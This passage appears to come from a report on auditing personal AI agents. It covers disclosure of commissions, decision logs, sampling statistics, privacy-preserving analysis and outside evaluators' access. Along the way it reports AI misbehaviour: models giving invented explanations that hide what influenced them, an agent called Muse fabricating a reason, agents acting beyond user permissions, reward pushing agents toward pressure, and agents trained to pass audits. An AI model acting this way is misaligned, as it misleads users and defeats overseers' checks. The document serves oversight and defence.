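Disclosing a human adviser's conflict of interest can leave the person getting the advice worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this in an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Estimators guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who had better information about the jar, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more from high guesses learned how their adviser earned money.

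Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The estimators allowed for some bias, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators' earnings. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, and that they may feel a warning frees them to give biased advice.

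Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In an experiment described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers won a prize only if the person picked the worse roll. When those advisers recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser hadn't mentioned this interest, compared with 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports this pattern across six experiments.

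Later, Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias as well as increase it, depending on whether advisers believe their setting expects them to put clients or themselves first. Sometimes disclosure has no effect. Maderer (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*, reports an experiment in which scientific reviewers judged papers the same way whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest.

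Training could produce the same exaggeration in a language model, even though the model has no conscience to ease. If a notice reduces sales and the provider keeps rewarding the agent for sales, the agent may learn to make up the loss with pushier messages. The overseer should therefore run the paired test for conflicts of interest with the notices switched on. Whether users feel obliged to please an agent is an open question, but an agent that shares their inside jokes seems more likely than a price-comparison site to make them feel that way.

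Some remedies that worked for human advice are easy to copy. People were much less likely to follow the bad recommendation when the disclosure came privately from an outside source. They were also less likely to follow it when they had time to think or could choose in private. So a notice should appear as a plain system label, never in the agent's own voice, and the offer should stay open until at least the next day.

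### Why the agent's own explanation may be wrong

Asking the agent why it sent a message is an unreliable way to produce a notice in many cases, though it is the easiest. In many agents, one component decides whether to send a message and another writes it. If the second component is told only to write about the internet bill, it has no record of the score that triggered the message or of the other events that nearly triggered one. If asked for a reason, it will generate a plausible one, just as it generates any other text.

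Using one model for both jobs doesn't solve this, because the explanation is new text, not a record of the earlier computation. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified their choices with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

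Models that reason at length before answering also don't always disclose what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old, and a current agent could do better or worse. But Muse did something similar this autumn when it made up an explanation, telling Jason Aten that it had read his notifications.

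An invented reason is worse than none because the user may act on it. Aten might have switched off notification access, which would have done nothing if the information had come from somewhere else.

### Drawing the notice from the log

The provider should build each notice from a record that the system makes when it decides to send the message. The record should include the triggering event, the data the agent read, any payment that depends on the user's response, and the experiment the message belongs to. Ordinary software, not the language model, then inserts these facts into fixed sentences.

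This is simple when a written rule triggers the message. A trained gate is harder, because it may combine hundreds of signals into one score. The provider can then find the reason by experiment, running the gate again with one input removed at a time. Suppose the gate sends a message when its score passes 0.5, and the message about the internet plan scored 0.71:

| Input removed | New score | Would the agent still have sent the message? |
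|---|---|---|
| The new bill | 0.08 | No |
| Her calendar | 0.70 | Yes |
| Notes on when she tends to accept | 0.66 | Yes |
| The commission | 0.69 | Yes |

The true reason for the message is the bill. If removing the commission had lowered the score to 0.42, the provider would have to state in the notice that the agent wouldn't have sent the message without the payment. No provider would want to print that, so it would do better to remove the commission from the decision.

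The method can miss a reason when two inputs carry the same information. If the higher price appears both in an email and in her bank records, removing either one changes nothing, so the provider also has to remove related inputs together. The method can also test only removable inputs. If the agent learned in training to favour paying partners, the log won't show it, and the overseer has to rely on the paired test.

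### One message with three notices

Suppose the woman with the television gets this message: "Your internet bill went up to $74. Northline offers the same speed for $55. Shall I switch you?" Northline, a fictional company, pays the agent's provider $40 for each new customer. Eastway, also fictional, charges $49 for the same speed and pays the agent's provider nothing.

| Notice | What she sees under the message |
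|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Vague | "We personalise suggestions using your activity. Some partners may compensate us." |
| Useful | "Northline pays us $40 if you switch. Eastway costs $49 and pays us nothing. Sent because a bill in your email today was $12 higher than last month's. We are testing two wordings of this message. Stop messages about bills." |

The vague notice is true, but it would fit any message the agent sends. She can't tell from it whether this partner pays, or what to change if she objects.

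Naming Eastway is the most valuable part of the useful notice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report that people barely discounted a single piece of biased advice, whether or not they knew about the conflict of interest. They gave it less weight when they got unbiased advice at the same time, but only if they knew which advice was biased and the bias was obvious. A user who learns only about the $40 has to guess how much it matters. If she also sees Eastway's price, she can tell that following the suggestion would cost her $6 a month.

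The notice also makes the suggestion look bad, which may be its main benefit because it gives the provider a reason to change the suggestion. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note that in research on health and safety warnings, the gains came more often from companies changing their behavior than from people reading the warnings. A provider that has to show Eastway's price under every Northline offer will probably start recommending Eastway.

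### Testing whether users understand

A provider can test whether its notices work by asking people, after they have answered or dismissed a real message, what made the agent send it and who makes money if they accept. Salvi and colleagues ran a similar test, asking participants whether the shopping assistant had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Average accuracy was only 35.1% even with the warning and labels, compared with 17.9% without them.

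The provider should randomly assign users to no notice, the vague notice or the useful one. The group without a notice is essential because people can guess or misremember. In the British experiment, 29.5% of people who saw no AI label later said they had seen one. At least half of the messages should involve no payment. Otherwise, someone who assumes that every suggestion earns a commission would be right most of the time.

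If each question has four possible answers, a person with no idea will be right a quarter of the time. For a share $s$ of correct answers and a guessing rate $g$, the share who understood is roughly

$$k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

Suppose 28% of people with no notice answer correctly, compared with 34% of those with the vague notice and 70% of those with the useful one. If the chance of guessing correctly, $g$, is 0.25, then about 4%, 12% and 60% understood. The margin of error on the raw percentages is at most about five points with 400 people in each group. The provider should repeat the test with people who have had the agent for several months, since users who read the notice in the first week may later stop noticing it.

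The people who followed bad advice 81% of the time knew exactly what their adviser stood to gain, so understanding isn't enough. The provider should also compare how many people in each group switch to Northline. If the useful notice raises comprehension but nearly everyone still picks the more expensive plan, it has not protected them.

### What disclosure cannot replace

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to weigh it, and an alternative if they don't like what they learn. It doesn't help when a user has authorised the agent to act without asking, because the agent has already acted by the time she reads the notice. It also doesn't reach the dinner guest whose quarrels are in the host's files.

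Even a good notice leaves most of the harm from a conflict of interest in place. If 60 of 100 users understand the Northline notice and half of those choose Eastway instead, up to 70 could still overpay by $72 a year. Taking the commission out of the agent's decisions could protect all 100, including those who never read notices. A notice also can't make up for a message sent at 11:40 at night, the use of health data without the user's consent, or a type of message that no trial has shown to help. An overseer can ask whether each message would be acceptable if the user ignored its notice. If not, the provider has to change the message.

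## Auditing the agent once it is in use

An agent can pass every test before launch and still go wrong in use. After six months of reading a real person's email, it may send very different messages from those it sent to trial accounts, and its provider may have replaced the model twice. An overseer therefore has to keep checking it, in eight steps:

1. Fix the claims that the audit will check, and the result that would refute each one.
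2. Obtain the agent's records, including those of moments when it stayed silent.
3. Draw a sample.
4. Score the messages in the sample.
5. Compare groups of users.
6. Report the results, including what the provider refused to show.
7. Require changes, or pause part of the agent.
8. Repeat the audit after each update to the model or the memory.

### Claims that an audit can refute

Early in 2026, OpenAI told users on its memory help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Zaman and Hoque argue that their data contradict this, because ChatGPT created 95% of the memories they studied without being asked. OpenAI could reply that users can delete any memory. The dispute can't be settled because the help page doesn't define control. A more specific claim, such as "ChatGPT stores health information only when the user asks it to", would be easy to check.

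Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar complaint about AI safety in general. Companies rarely make structured claims that someone else could verify or refute, so talk of auditing them is premature. Cotra is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which nobody knows how to measure well. Unrequested messages are easier to measure, so a provider has less excuse for vague claims about them. For the agent in the limit sheet, the claims could include these:

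| Claim | Evidence | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Users get at most three unrequested items a day across all channels | Delivery records | A fourth item on more than 1 in 1,000 user-days |
| At least one price alert in five meets a real need | Scored messages and brief questions to users | Precision below 20% |
| Signs of distress stop product suggestions for 48 hours | Trial accounts and messages to users in distress | Any confirmed exception |
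| Deleted memories no longer affect messages | The deletion test | Any message that uses the deleted detail |

The auditor should fix the last column before seeing any data. Otherwise the provider can argue afterwards that whatever the audit found was acceptable.

### Records for every decision point

The next table shows what the agent should record, using two decisions about the woman with the television.

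| Record | The agent sent a message | The agent stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new internet bill | An email about a lower price for her television |
| Data used | This month's bill and last month's | The email and her order confirmation |
| Options considered | Silence or a suggestion, which scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.5 | Silence or a suggestion, which scored 0.44 |
| Message | The exact text, notice, time and channel | None |
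| Approval | She agreed to switch supplier | None needed |
| Reaction | She opened the message after 20 minutes | She asked about a refund four days later, after the deadline |

The agent's silence cost her $300. Without the record in the last column, nobody would know that the agent had seen the lower price and decided not to mention it.

Each record should also include the version of the model, instructions and memory in use, and any payment that depended on the user's answer. If the moment was part of a trial, the record should include the probability of sending a message. An approval counts only if it appears in the ledger of permissions, which Tang and colleagues keep separate from the agent's guesses.

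An agent that decides once a minute, 16 hours a day, whether to message its user makes 960 decisions per user per day, or 9.6 billion for 10 million users. The provider can keep a short entry for each decision (the time, trigger, score and version) and full records for every message, every near miss and a random 1 in 1,000 of the other decisions not to send a message.

Meta promises Muse's users a "complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". This is useful to someone who wants to know whether Muse has emailed her boss. But it isn't enough for an audit, for several reasons:

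- A trail of actions leaves out the silences. An agent that reports discounts only at shops that pay its provider could have a spotless trail.
- An action doesn't reveal its reason. The trail might list a reminder sent at 10:05 pm but not the note that this user gives in to short nudges after ten, which is the kind of note TIME found in Muse's instructions.
- Each user sees only her own trail. A bias that costs her 60 cents a month becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of users.
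- Bystanders can't see the trail at all, even when it is about them.

### How many messages to check

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen messages and finds no serious failures, such as a dangerous health tip or another person's bank balance. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of finding none in $n$ messages is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

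$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor finds no serious failures in a random sample of 3,000 messages, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. An agent with 10 million users who each get three messages a day sends 30 million messages daily, so this result is consistent with up to 30,000 serious failures a day. To lower the limit to 30 a day, the auditor would need to check three million messages and find no failures.

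The real limit is often higher. If the auditor recognises only 80% of serious failures, there could still be as many as 37,500 a day when the auditor finds none in the sample. The sample also has to cover many users. If all 3,000 messages come from 100 users, and failures come from faults in the agent's memory of particular users, the audit has in effect checked only 100 cases. It can't rule out a fault that affects 3% of users, or 300,000 people. The auditor should therefore take one message from each of 3,000 users.

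A random sample also contains few of the messages most likely to do harm. Suppose 2% of messages go to vulnerable users or concern sensitive topics, and that these fail much more often than the rest:

| | Vulnerable users or sensitive topics | All other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 600,000 | 29.4 million |
| True failure rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| Failures a day | 12,000 | 2,940 |
| Failures expected in 3,000 random messages | 1.2 | 0.3 |
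| Failures expected in a sample of 2,000 sensitive and 1,000 other messages | 40 | 0.1 |

The random sample has a 22% chance of containing no failures, although nearly 15,000 happen every day. The weighted sample would almost certainly reveal the problem and give an estimated failure rate of roughly 1.4% to 2.6% for sensitive messages.

In exchange, the auditor learns less about ordinary messages, since a sample of 1,000 with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. The weighted sample also overstates the overall failure rate, because about 1.3% of its messages are failures, compared with 0.05% of all messages. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of all messages and adds the results.

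To include more vulnerable users in the sample, the auditor has to find them, which could mean creating a list of people who are depressed or in debt. It is safer to select users by message topic and by existing settings, such as teenage accounts, and to invite users to volunteer. The provider should discard the labels used for selection once the sample is drawn. This method will miss some vulnerable users, so part of the sample should always be random.

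The auditor should also sample periods when the agent did not contact the user. Most are uneventful, so the auditor should concentrate on those followed by a late fee, a missed appointment or a question from the user about information the agent already had.

### Scoring messages and comparing groups

Two people should score each message separately. They should see the information the agent had at the time, but not whether the provider stood to gain from the message. They judge whether the user needed the message, whether it was true, whether it stayed within the limits set for the agent, and whether it put improper pressure on the user. Since outsiders often can't tell whether a user needed a message, the provider can also ask a random share of users directly.

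A language model can check simple facts, such as whether a message arrived during quiet hours, but it is poor at judging whether users would trust an agent. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and surrounding software. When agents went further than users had allowed, the trust scores from AI judges changed little and mainly followed how useful the work was. People in the same study judged these agents much more harshly. An AI judge might therefore approve an agent that switched a user's internet supplier without asking, as long as it found a good price.

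AI judges can also be too generous. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 rated customer-service conversations higher overall than the human participants did, by 18% of the rating scale.

When failures are rare, most of an automatic detector's flags can be false alarms, as with the alerts to trusted contacts. If the detector catches 80% of the failures in the example and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, only about 4% of the messages it flags will be failures. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes automatic detection of psychological risk in chatbot replies, warns against treating a flag as evidence that a particular user came to harm. An auditor should use flags to choose which messages people read next.

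The auditor then uses the holdout group and the paired test on the live agent to check whether its messages still help and whether payments affect those messages. The auditor should also compare failure rates between teenagers and adults, and between people who write in different languages, because a good average can hide a group that the agent serves badly.

### Protecting private data during the audit

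**Analysis inside the provider's systems.** The auditor can send questions to the provider's computers and receive only statistics. Google's researchers built a tool for this, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe. It groups chatbot conversations by subject and summarises each group under *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records, a method $M$ must satisfy

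$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $S$. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less anyone can learn about whether she was in the data.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study what people ask Google's image tool, Nano Banana, to do. Users often upload pictures of themselves and their families, and the researchers couldn't look at individual images or conversations.

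Ordinary summaries offer much less protection. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a summary that includes someone's email address next to the topic "anxiety medication side effects".

Differential privacy adds random noise, which makes it poor at finding rare failures. Suppose each person can add at most three failures to the day's count, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. With the standard type of noise, the reported count is within about nine of the true one 95% of the time. That hardly affects a count of 30,000, but a true count of 8 could come out as 0 or 17. The auditor also has to trust the provider to run the analysis honestly, but can check this by planting 100 known failures in trial accounts and seeing how many the analysis finds.

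This kind of auditing will become harder if Meta introduces its planned encryption for Muse, which would prevent even Meta from reading the messages. Meta could still let software inside each machine score the messages and, if the user agrees, send out only the counts.

**Data donors.** Users can request their data and donate it to researchers, as in the study by Dash and colleagues. This doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but donors aren't typical users. In that study, 58 of the 80 donors were men and only two were 65 or older. All had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. An audit with the same requirements would miss everyone who quit after a week because the agent contacted them too often.

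Donors can also share only the data that the provider exports, and ChatGPT's exports seem to no longer include memory entries. A regulator could require providers to include the decision records in their exports.

Donated data can still harm people after names are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies what AI systems can infer about people from ChatGPT histories stripped of identifying details. Its researchers restricted access to their team and left data on Indian donors' caste out of the analysis because it was so sensitive. A personal agent's records need at least as much care, because they also contain emails from people who never agreed to donate their data.

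Testing an agent with simulated users puts no real person's privacy at risk and lets auditors stage crises that would be unethical to stage with a volunteer. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), outside researchers used invented personas to test what five commercial agents reveal from memory. In one test, they deleted the chat history and memory, waited 48 hours and tried to recover the information.

Simulated people are easier to please than real ones. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play customers dealing with the same airline and shop agents. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They would probably also put up with needless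 messages without objecting.

Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real Americans and found that simulation overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others. An auditor can therefore use simulated users to find failures, but not to estimate how often failures happen or to conclude that vulnerable people are safe.

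### Does logging everything create new surveillance?

A privacy advocate could object that these records are worse than the problem they are meant to solve. They would show when a user was awake, which emails worried her and which suggestions she couldn't resist. The provider could use them to build a better profile of what persuades her, and hackers or officials could obtain them.

A court might override a promise to delete these records. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. People who know that such records exist may also stop asking for help. *CanaryBench* raises this risk even for published summaries.

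Since the agent has already read the user's emails, a log can point to them without copying them. This exposes less of her private information, but the pattern of pointers still reveals some. If she deletes an email, the auditor can no longer check a message the agent based on it. That loss is acceptable because her right to delete should come before a complete audit.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* proposes scoring only what the AI writes, then encrypting the scores, restricting access to them and deleting them when they are no longer needed. It also proposes testing the detectors on synthetic and outside data, so that nobody has to read users' conversations routinely. Scoring only the AI's writing suits a chatbot better than a personal agent, because the agent's messages can repeat private details about its user, as in "You're barely sleeping". Auditors also can't tell from a message alone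 whether the user needed it.

Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything forever, but it doesn't rule out keeping records for a short time. A provider could delete full records after 90 days unless someone has reported harm, and keep only counts after that. It should store the records separately, bar the agent and the advertising and training teams from using them, and log everyone who opens them. If it kept no records, the provider would still have the user's emails and its notes on what persuades her, but nobody else could check how it used them.

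### Who can audit

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Can see every record and fix a fault the same day | Judges its own product and chooses what to publish |
| Assessors the provider brings in | Combine internal access with outside expertise | Depend on the provider for access, and sometimes for income |
| Regulators | Can demand records and changes | Often lack technical staff and act late |
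| Outside researchers | Choose their own questions and publish freely | See only trial accounts, donated data and public information |

No single auditor is enough, so the terms on which auditors get access matter a great deal. The EU's Digital Services Act and recent agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are useful models for those terms.

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and their fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the report but can remove confidential information. If the verdict isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations or why it won't.

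The Act also lets researchers apply for internal data to study risks to society. A national regulator vets them, and they must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

This is the best existing model for publication, but it may not cover personal agents. An agent that writes privately to each user isn't obviously a platform or a search engine, and one with 10 million users would be far below the threshold anyway.

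Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives assessors deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. It can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

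The weakness of this arrangement showed within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had the right to disclose it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked a METR review completely but redacted nothing. That review relied on only one internal report, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to hide. Deeper access gives a company more to redact, which makes the right to describe redactions more important.

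OpenAI agreed to a more limited scheme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project without payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings.
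- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

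None of these agreements covers the messages that personal agents send. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* limits the initial work to alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo, for example, is studying whether models secretly work against their developers. A dot could pass that assessment and still pester its user, keep notes on her sister or recommend whichever shop pays most.

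Testing the model alone would also miss the effects of the software around it, which in a personal agent includes the memory, the delivery schedule and the approval rules. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators can overlook the effect of surrounding software.

A regulator could approve the auditor, and the provider would pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The auditor would examine the complete agent and its decision records. The provider could ask for redactions to protect users or security, but the regulator would rule on them and see the full report. The auditor could always publish which of its requests the provider refused. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including how to pay for them.

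### When to pause the agent

If an audit finds a serious enough problem, the provider should pause part of the agent even before finding the cause. The pause should be as narrow as possible, because users may depend on the rest of the agent.

| Finding | What to pause |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case of one user's data reaching another | All messages that use that source of data |
| One payment, email or cancellation without valid approval | Every action of that type |
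| One message that encourages self-harm or discourages someone from getting help | Unrequested messages on health and mood |
| Invented facts about money, health or safety in more than 1 in 10,000 messages on these subjects | Unrequested messages on the affected subject |
| Deleted information reappears | Messages based on memory |
| The agent fails the paired test | Unrequested product suggestions of that type |
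| Decision records are missing or altered | All unrequested messages |

These thresholds are judgements, and an overseer could set others. Reminders the user asked for, such as one to take her medicine, should continue unless they are causing the problem.

Muse's messages about unfamiliar bank accounts show why the pause shouldn't wait for an explanation. Meta would have been right to stop messages about bank accounts until it knew whether the balances were leaked or invented.

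Users need an easy way to report harm. Every message should have a "report a problem" button. Pressing it should keep the message's decision record past the usual deletion date and prompt the user to choose whether a person may read that record. The provider should review serious reports within a day and send them to the overseer within 72 hours, the GDPR's limit for notifying regulators of many data breaches. Bystanders need a public form that doesn't require an account.

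Because users will miss many failures, the overseer should compare user reports with the failures found in the sample. If users reported only 2 of the 40 failures in the sample, the true number of failures is probably about 20 times the number users report.

### Repeating the audit after updates

A new model, a new memory system or a few new lines of instructions can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. Before each release, the provider should run the old and new versions on the same stored decision points, with users' consent, and have people score a sample of the cases where the two differ. The auditor should keep some test situations secret so that the provider can't train the agent to pass them.

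The provider should then release the new version to 1% of users. If an agent has 10 million users and sends each of them three messages a day, this group would receive 300,000 messages a day. If 0.1% of those messages are serious failures, there would be about 300 failures a day, compared with 30,000 in a full release. The 300,000 messages would still be enough to find fairly rare problems, provided that someone scores enough of them.

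A faulty memory update is harder to reverse than a faulty model. The provider can restore the old model in minutes, but by then the new system may have rewritten what the agent remembers about 100,000 people. The provider therefore has to keep the previous version of each memory, except for anything the user has deleted, until the new system passes its audit. It also has to repeat the deletion test after the new system has run for several nights.
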